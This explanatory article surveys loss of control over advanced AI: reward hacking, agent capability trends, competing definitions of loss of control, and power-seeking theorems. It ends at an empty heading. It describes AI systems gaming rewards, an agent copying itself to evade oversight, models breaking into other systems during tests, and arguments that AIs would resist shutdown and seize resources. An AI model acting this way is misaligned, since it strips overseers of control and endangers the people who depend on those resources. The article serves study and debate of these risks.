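# Loss of control over advanced AI, the taking of vital resources, and the pressure of commercial competition

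## Background: the systems, the companies and the worry

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some researchers and AI company leaders think future systems could reach that point and then take the computing power, money, energy or infrastructure that everyone else depends on. Critics of the industry add that companies profit from speed and size, so the firms closest to the danger have reason to be less careful than it requires. Both views have serious opponents. Some computer scientists think the scenario rests on a mistaken picture of what machines are like, and defenders of the industry think slowing it down would do more harm than good.

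### From a trained model to an agent

The systems at issue start out as *models*. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output falls from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. With text, the task is usually to predict what comes next. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has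 absorbed a great deal about the world but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. The second stage, post-training, makes the base model usable.

Part of post-training is more imitation, on examples that the developer has picked. The part that matters most for arguments about control is *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a prompt x with an output y, and some process gives that output a score, R(x, y), called the *reward*. The training procedure then shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which pushes up the average reward over many prompts. Scores come from people who rate answers or, where a computer can check the result, from an automatic test. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses, and it does not show whether the model enjoys or wants anything.

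Training of this kind strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, but the score only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose the reward for a programming task depends on passing ten tests. A program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers earns the same full marks as one that solves the problem. Engineers call this a reward hack. Reward hacks are common enough that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, searches for them as part of the procedure described on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and has several people review suspicious runs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term "proxy gaming" for the general problem of a system that optimises a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

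*Alignment* is the extent to which a system acts as its developers and users intend. WGCU, in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), adds the everyday sense of being harmless and in keeping with human values. A system shows *misalignment* when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. The definition includes behaviour because behaviour is usually visible, while whether a model has aims at all is disputed. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so nobody can currently settle that dispute by inspecting the weights.

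A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account. To make one, the developer wraps a model in ordinary software, called "scaffolding", that runs a loop. The software gives the model the user's goal, and the model writes a next step, such as a command to search a directory. The software executes the command and returns the result, then the model writes another step, and so on until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it. Because an agent acts directly, Bengio and colleagues point out, it is harder for people to step in before its mistakes cause harm.

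### What the systems could do in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading agents could complete long, well-specified programming jobs largely on their own and had begun to speed up AI research, but they still did poorly at work that calls for judgment. METR researchers introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. They put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving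 rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays the main results from MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

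The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. At t = h the chance is one half, but this is an average, and results differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, who are slower than someone who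 knows it well. METR concludes that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

The trend line also needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He also argues that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses little or no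 data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. METR accepts the direction of Naam's point, describing its own tasks as much cleaner than real labour. It remains unclear how large the gap is and whether it is widening, as Naam thinks.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to faster progress, though outsiders cannot check much of it. METR spent eleven weeks examining how far AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, by the central estimate, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in charge of the work. Staff who use the strongest internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they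 would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a rough doubling of the overall pace, unless something other than individual output limits progress or the staff overestimate their productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### The companies

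A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind division; Meta; and SpaceXAI, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These companies sell subscriptions to chat products, and they charge other firms by usage to build on their models through a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers now raise far more than that, because they need computing power both to serve customers and to train the next model.

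Anthropic's finances are the most visible because it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI remained private. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. WGCU gives $16.3 billion for the first half, which leaves about $16.9 billion for July to September, more than the previous two quarters combined. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (Irish Times, 2026) also reports a $26 billion private placement led by the company's main hardware and data-centre providers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. It puts Anthropic's cash at about $230 billion and its planned spending on computing infrastructure at $900 billion by 2045. Some of the firms that sell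 Anthropic computing power therefore also own part of it, so they profit from its growth as both suppliers and shareholders.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was developing AI safely, and the company still presents safety as its purpose. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named loss of control as one of the technology's risks. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, in Hindustan Times, quotes his pledge, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The pledge is better evidence of Amodei's intentions than of what a listed company will do when a rival pulls ahead.

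### The history of the worry

The idea is much older than the companies. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler in 1951 when he argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

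In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might give a machine a purpose that only resembles the one they want, and then find that it works too fast for them to interfere. The reward hack is a small modern example. *AI industry debate*, in the Korea Times, puts his warning a little more strongly, as one about machines that seek their own objectives while humans are unable to stop them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that change could be sudden, because a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

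For decades this remained a matter for specialists, even after the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a book-length case in *Superintelligence* (2014). The public argument began in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking developers to pause the training of the most advanced systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, cut his estimate of the time to general-purpose AI from between 20 and 50 years to 20 or less, and left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which urged the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing nuclear war and pandemics. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed. The statement gives no argument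 or probability, so the signatures show concern but not agreement on how the disaster would happen.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagreed with them, arguing that even a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone built that drive into it. Other researchers dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction because they did not expect human-level AI soon. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By mid-September, according to The Korea Times, Amodei was calling for a slower pace and an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the company's conduct.

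### Three claims that can come apart

The worry as people usually state it combines three claims:

1. People could lose control of advanced AI systems.
2. A system outside human control would take resources that people need.
3. The companies that build such systems gain from haste.

A reader can accept or reject each of these claims separately. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat the "AI race" and "rogue AIs" as different sources of risk. They attribute the first to the environment in which developers work and the second to the systems themselves. One reader might think that companies benefit from rushing but that the worst results are unreliable products and easier misuse. Another might think that even a single cautious laboratory with no competitor would find it hard to keep control, in which case ending the race would give researchers more time but would not solve the technical problem.

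The claim about resources also needs its own argument, because an agent could escape its developer's control, for instance by copying itself to an unmonitored server, and still gather nothing beyond what its task requires. Those who expect it to take more usually appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including survival and resources. LeCun's objection, if it is right, counts against this argument but not against the commercial complaint.

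The feared outcome will happen only if control fails and the uncontrolled system takes what people need. Commercial pressure to move quickly, if it is real, makes a failure of control more likely, but control may fail without it.

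## What it means to lose control of an AI system

Researchers and lawmakers have not agreed on what counts as losing control of an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a shared definition and found none. They found little help in older industries. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source.

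### Five definitions in use

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has one of the most demanding definitions of loss of control, which requires that general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting in 2025, uses nearly the same wording. RAND, an American research institute, applies the term to situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences follow. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

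The broadest definition is in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of conduct, any one of which counts as a loss of control. The list includes subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also behaving contrary to instructions. Read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

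The definitions differ most over recovery. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. This meets the EU definition, because the users could not direct the agent reliably, but not the Safety Report's, because they easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", one with a significant effect on the EU market. Their reading is sensible, but it adds a condition about the size of the effect that the definition lacks. The Safety Report's phrase "no clear path" leaves open whether people have lost control if they could regain it only after many months and at ruinous cost.

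Writers also disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Some, including Hendrycks and colleagues, appear to expect loss of control once machines are more intelligent than people, while others tie it to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". None of the five definitions above explicitly requires superhuman ability, though the Singapore definition gives the example of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people.

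Definitions also differ in whether they are based on oversight, as RAND's is, or on control, as the Safety Report's is. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing and correct it, and they can lose sight of what it is doing before they lose the power to stop it. For example, an agent that disables its own activity log has escaped part of its oversight, but an engineer can still cut the power. The same incident could therefore meet one definition and not the other.

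### A scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues respond by grading events on two measures instead of looking for a single boundary. *Severity* is how many people an event harms and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires stopping both the AI system and the process it has already set off. For example, if an agent has released a virus, deleting the agent keeps it from doing more damage but doesn't stop the virus from spreading.

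Their scale has three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at enormous cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction.

To see where existing scenarios fall, they read 130 works and kept the passages that explain in causal detail how an AI system could cause an outcome. Each passage also had to fit at least one of four definitions (all those above except RAND's). That left 40 scenarios, and they could estimate the monetary cost of the outcome for only 12.

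The prices rest on rough analogies. In one scenario an AI helps terrorist groups make and release biological weapons around the world, and Stix and colleagues price it at $14.4 trillion by averaging two estimates of the cost of COVID-19. In another, an email assistant gradually makes people anxious about writing to each other. They assume one extra percentage point of anxiety disorders among American adults and arrive at $6.3 billion a year. Extinction comes to $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. A formula then converts dollars into a score:

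score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the level at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. Four of the twelve scenarios count as strict loss, and all four are extinctions. The other eight count as bounded loss, and none scores below 62.

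Each scenario's single cost estimate is used for both severity and persistence, so all 12 points lie on the diagonal and the chart shows only one dimension. Stix and colleagues think this shortcut is close enough for these scenarios, and they recommend further research on cases where severity and persistence differ. They also infer from the empty lower part of the chart that the term "loss of control" does not cover small events. That inference is weak because people who write about AI disasters seldom describe minor mishaps, so their scenarios would cluster near the top whatever the term meant.

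A bigger problem is that the scale measures damage rather than control. An AI system that ran a country's hospitals well would score zero until something went wrong, even if nobody could switch it off.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues call this kind of danger a *state of vulnerability*. An AI system in this state has, or could get for itself, enough ability, resources, tools and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger may be misalignment or what they call pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to the system's aims. They give the example of early OpenAI models, which explained the word "distribute" when asked about one rare string of characters.

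Society can enter the state of vulnerability when people put a capable system in charge of something critical, either to save money or because competitors are doing the same, or when a system gains access that nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues expect this to happen eventually, since AI abilities are growing and so are the rewards for using them widely. They argue that most paths from there end in a loss of control. Developers may not solve misalignment, and even if they do, nobody can guarantee that a system will run for years without a serious fault, so each deployment carries a risk.

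If each of n deployments carries an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, at a rate that depends on p. After a hundred deployments, the chance of having avoided disaster is 37% if p is one in a hundred, but 99.99% if p is one in a million. Stix and colleagues do not estimate p, and many malfunctions, like the one with the rare string, would do little harm even in a system with wide access. They make a good case that nobody can promise safety, but they have not yet shown that disaster is likely.

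They think people could prevent the danger from being realized through close monitoring, narrow permissions and emergency plans. But people can't tell from a year without incident whether the safeguards are working or the trigger hasn't come yet.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that none of this explains what it is to *have* control. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which a player may win but not reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. A person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole can set goals, and some AI agents may be able to as well, with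 no assumption that they are conscious.

On this account, asking whether control exists makes little sense without asking who has it and over what. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver turns a corner. People could also lose control of something they need even if every AI system obeys its operator, or keep control of it even if some systems disobey.

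Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, and control fails when any one of them is not met. The controller must be able to set goals and change them. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals on the disputed matter. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road fails to change a goal, and misses a flight and a holiday that a small detour would have saved. They also include recommendation software that radicalises its users in this kind of failure, because the users still set goals but replace productive ones with worse ones.

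Control also requires a working *control loop*, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to see what changed. Any stage can fail. Sensing failed on Air France flight 447, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Decision-making failed before the Challenger disaster of 1986, when managers chose to launch even though engineers had correctly identified the danger of launching in the cold. Intervention fails when a truck driver sees a hazard and decides to stop, but the brakes don't work.

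The system also needs enough *variety* of response, an idea that Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. If the surroundings can produce a hundred disturbances that each call for a different response, a system with ten responses will fail against at least ninety. A system may also be able to do more (its intrinsic variety) than it does in practice (its effective variety). A boiler may have the power to heat a house through a blizzard and still fail because someone has capped its output. AI can leave a system short of variety without gaining any control itself. For example, if AI produces fake court evidence and fake submissions to research journals in bulk, they can overwhelm procedures that used to be adequate.

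Finally, where the goals of the parts affect the whole, they must be *aligned* with its goals. The delivery company is unaffected if a driver wants to learn the guitar after work, but Air Canada was affected when its chatbot gave discounts against company policy. This requirement often conflicts with the previous one, because an agent with broad permissions can deal with more surprises but also has more ways to work against the people who deployed it.

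Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, is old and common, and that AI far below human level can cause it. Their definition is so broad that it includes a burnt-out heater. A subtler problem is that whoever sets a goal also judges what counts as attainable and reliable, and can stay in control by giving up a failed goal for an easier one. People whose options AI had steadily narrowed could then remain "in control" by learning to want less. Chin and colleagues partly address this by treating the switch to a worse goal as a failure when it endangers a higher one, but that doesn't help once people have lowered their highest goals as well.

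They also mention a more radical objection, that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. They would agree if this means absolute control, because no person or institution has ever had absolute control over anything. But a government that steers its economy badly still differs from one that cannot steer it at all, and a useful definition has to distinguish the two.

### Misuse, malfunction and delegation

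In a case of *misuse*, somebody controls the AI system, and the harm comes from what that person wants. A thief who uses an agent to empty bank accounts is directing it and can call it off. If he releases an agent that later ignores his instructions as well as everyone else's, misuse has led to a loss of control, and arresting him will not stop the agent.

After an *ordinary malfunction*, people can still stop the system with little effort or disruption. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, which Stix and colleagues class as a deviation. They use "malfunction" for misalignment as well as for pure faults, and they treat it as a necessary trigger for loss of control but never sufficient by itself. "Necessary" seems too strong, because someone could deliberately build an agent to resist shutdown and then release it.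 That agent would be outside everyone's control while working exactly as its maker intended.

People who hand a task to an AI system keep control as long as they can take the task back. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that more control in one place tends to mean less in another, so a manager may have to leave experts alone to get a good result. People become dependent on the system when they no longer have the staff, skills or equipment to take the task back. If this happened across whole economies and governments, it would be what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

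### Three test cases

Whether each of three hypothetical cases counts as loss of control depends on the definition used. The system in each case runs on a general-purpose model, so that no definition excludes it from the start.

- A trading program sells into a falling market and drives prices down for twenty minutes, until the exchange halts trading and the firm shuts the program off.
- An agent whose job is to tidy a company's servers copies itself to a second machine. An engineer notices and deletes both copies within an hour.
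- A grid operator can switch off the AI that balances electricity supply and demand. The staff who used to do the work have left, however, and the grid cannot run without it. The AI has followed every instruction.

| Definition | Trading crash | Copied agent | Dependent grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | No | No | No |
| RAND | Arguably | Doubtful, since no harm followed | No |
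| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, if the program exceeded its intended scope | Yes | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Depends on how one counts the cost | Deviation | State of vulnerability |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the firm, no for the exchange | Yes, for one goal and under an hour | Partly |

The crash shows why a single cost figure is a weak basis for classification. Investors may lose hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, then recover nearly all of it a few minutes later. An analyst who measures the loss when prices are lowest would classify the crash as a bounded loss of control, while one who waits for the recovery may classify it as a deviation. Chin and colleagues give more weight to whose control is in question. The firm lost control of its trading, but the exchange's prepared response worked.

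The copied agent does almost no damage, so on the scale of severity and persistence it ranks with an unwanted online purchase. Most engineers would find the copying far more alarming than the purchase. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and an agent's ability to leave its machine is a good candidate. The ranking also depends on what the engineer could see, because the company has not regained control if there was a third copy that nobody found.

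On the grid, the AI is obedient and the off switch works, so a definition of lost control based only on the AI's conduct would not cover this case. The operator can press the switch but will not, because customers would lose power. As long as the AI works well, the operator still controls whether customers have power but can no longer choose another way to supply it.

### The risk of false alarms

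Using one term for all three cases invites false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that if people say "loss of control" about every deleted database, officials may come to dismiss the whole subject as speculation and miss the early signs of a serious case. They propose the three degrees to prevent this, calling small events "deviations" and reserving "loss of control" for the bounded and strict kinds.

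This works at the bottom of the scale and less well above it. Bounded loss of control starts at $1.4 billion and ends just short of extinction. It includes both the anxious email users and a pandemic that kills at least a quarter of humanity, which Stix and colleagues estimate would cost $120 trillion, about 19,000 times as much as the email case. They expect later research to divide the category further. The final cost of an escaped agent is also unknown while it is still running, which is when an alarm would be most useful. A separate estimate of persistence would help more then, because engineers can immediately ask whether they can still stop the system and what they would have to give up to do so.

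## Why resources are useful for almost any goal

A machine may try to keep running, or to gather money and computing power, because these things help it do whatever else it is trying to do. This is the standard reply to Yann LeCun's objection that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name of instrumental convergence. The reasoning is sound, but philosophers disagree about how much it predicts, which depends largely on what the machine must give up to get the extra resources.

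### Final goals and useful ones

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had already made a similar case for most of them.

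Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to making fewer, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. A system that calculates the digits of pi can always use another data centre to calculate more of them.

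Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer a system's final goal from its intelligence, but convergence would still let people predict the steps it will take toward that goal.

An AI could seek resources without malice or consciousness. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing equipment while trying to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) points out that such a machine might know that people would disapprove. But it searches for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and letting people use resources for other purposes makes a proof less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate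 Humanity?*, accept that resources can become useful to a system in this way without any hostility, but add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

### Free options never hurt

The core of the argument is a simple fact about choice. Let S be the set of results that an agent can bring about from its present position, some of which may be gambles, and let u(x) be the expected utility of result x, the average value the agent places on it once chance has played its part. An agent that chooses well gets

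V(S) = the largest u(x) among all x in S

Giving an agent more options never makes its best option worse, because it can still pick its favourite from the original set. Someone with a million dollars can do everything that someone with a thousand can, because they can leave the rest unspent. By doing nothing, a system that survives can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Similarly, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, since the agent can ignore it.

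The inequality allows a tie, so it doesn't show that the agent gains anything. It also applies only when the extra options have no drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that more options take longer to consider and may provoke resentment in people who have fewer. He also describes a case in which someone has reliably predicted whether an agent will hand over one paperclip, and has given it a hundred if the prediction was that it would. On one common view of rational choice, the agent would give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, because it expects that its later self, once informed, would refuse to hand over the one. Such cases need a very good predictor, but they show that knowing more can leave an agent worse off.

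### What a cost does to the odds

A small calculation shows how much it matters what an agent must give up for resources. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second lets the agent choose freely among three others. Since we don't know what the agent wants, we treat its utility for each of the four outcomes as an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

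Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite therefore lies behind the second door three times in four, and the agent goes there 75% of the time. Now suppose that the second door costs 0.3 to open, on the same scale. If m is the highest of the three utilities, the agent pays only when the outcome behind the first door is worth less than m − 0.3. The probability density of m is 3m², so the chance that the agent pays is

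∫ (m − 0.3) × 3m² dm, from m = 0.3 to m = 1, which is about 0.45

With n outcomes behind the second door and a cost of c, the same steps give n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

| Outcomes behind the second door | Free | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 69% | 49% |

With three outcomes behind the second door, the agent is more likely to refuse it than choose it once the penalty for choosing it passes about 0.25. Adding outcomes raises the chance that the agent chooses the second door, but at a penalty of 0.3 that chance never rises above 70%, because an agent that expects more than 0.7 from the first door has nothing to gain from the second. Risk has a similar effect. If the second door carries no penalty but leaves the agent with nothing one time in three, the random agent chooses it exactly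 half the time.

Nobody knows what a cost of 0.3 would mean for a real system. Some people expect a superintelligent system's costs to be low. Gallow objects that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling it low assumes something about the agent's desires, which is inconsistent with the orthogonality thesis. He is right about time and effort, which an agent may or may not mind. But greater ability also reduces the risk of failure, and that makes the second door more attractive whatever the agent wants.

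### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of counting to long sequences of choices. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action that moves the world to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less in that total.

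They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from its current position, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

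Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose that shutdown leads to one permanent state, while continuing to run gives the agent a choice of three. Their proof uses the fact that if a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other three states makes continuing best. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, continuing is best in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange four different rewards, the same 75% as with the free doors. The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform or independent. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have the necessary symmetry.

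Turner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the choice that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. A traveller at a crossroads has the most options while standing still, but must leave to reach nearly any destination.

The main theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser, and it counts possible reward functions regardless of which ones developers are likely to use. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they leave the link between optimal policies and trained systems to later work. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how little such theorems may imply about catastrophe.

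In the 2022 dissertation, Turner extended the results to "retargetable" procedures, which can produce different outcomes when someone changes their settings. Many training methods are retargetable. He also predicted that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

He has since become more cautious. Critics had told him that an optimal policy is more like a complete answer sheet than a skill, so what is true of it may not be true of a trained network. He came to think that ignoring them had been a serious error. He later thought the theorems were interesting for what they imply about goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning, not about optimal policies for a reward function. This matters because a network trained on a reward function could end up with quite different goals, or with nothing that should be called a goal.

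### Options that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result that doesn't rely on step-by-step rewards. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, where each position offers a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent has more power when this set is larger. It maximises expected utility, using a utility function drawn at random. The draw could produce any function, favours no outcome over another, and almost certainly gives the agent a preference between some outcomes.

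If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, this random agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one, though it may be indifferent between them. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Extra money, energy or computing power could extend the set in this way if it raised the chance of success at anything the agent might try. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised.

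Gallow objects that such a thesis is easy to establish and uninteresting. If "power" means an ability that helps with one's ends and requires no sacrifice, then power is useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also show something about what an agent will give up, since an agent that prefers the larger set will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

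The results are much weaker for choices that open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict, for every such random agent, which option it is more likely to choose. His proof compares two options. With ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

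An agent that is happy with every outcome except one takes the first option, because it rules out the one outcome the agent doesn't want. An agent that wants just one outcome takes the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is. Nobody can say without knowing something about the goals that AI systems will have, and instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

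### What random desires predict

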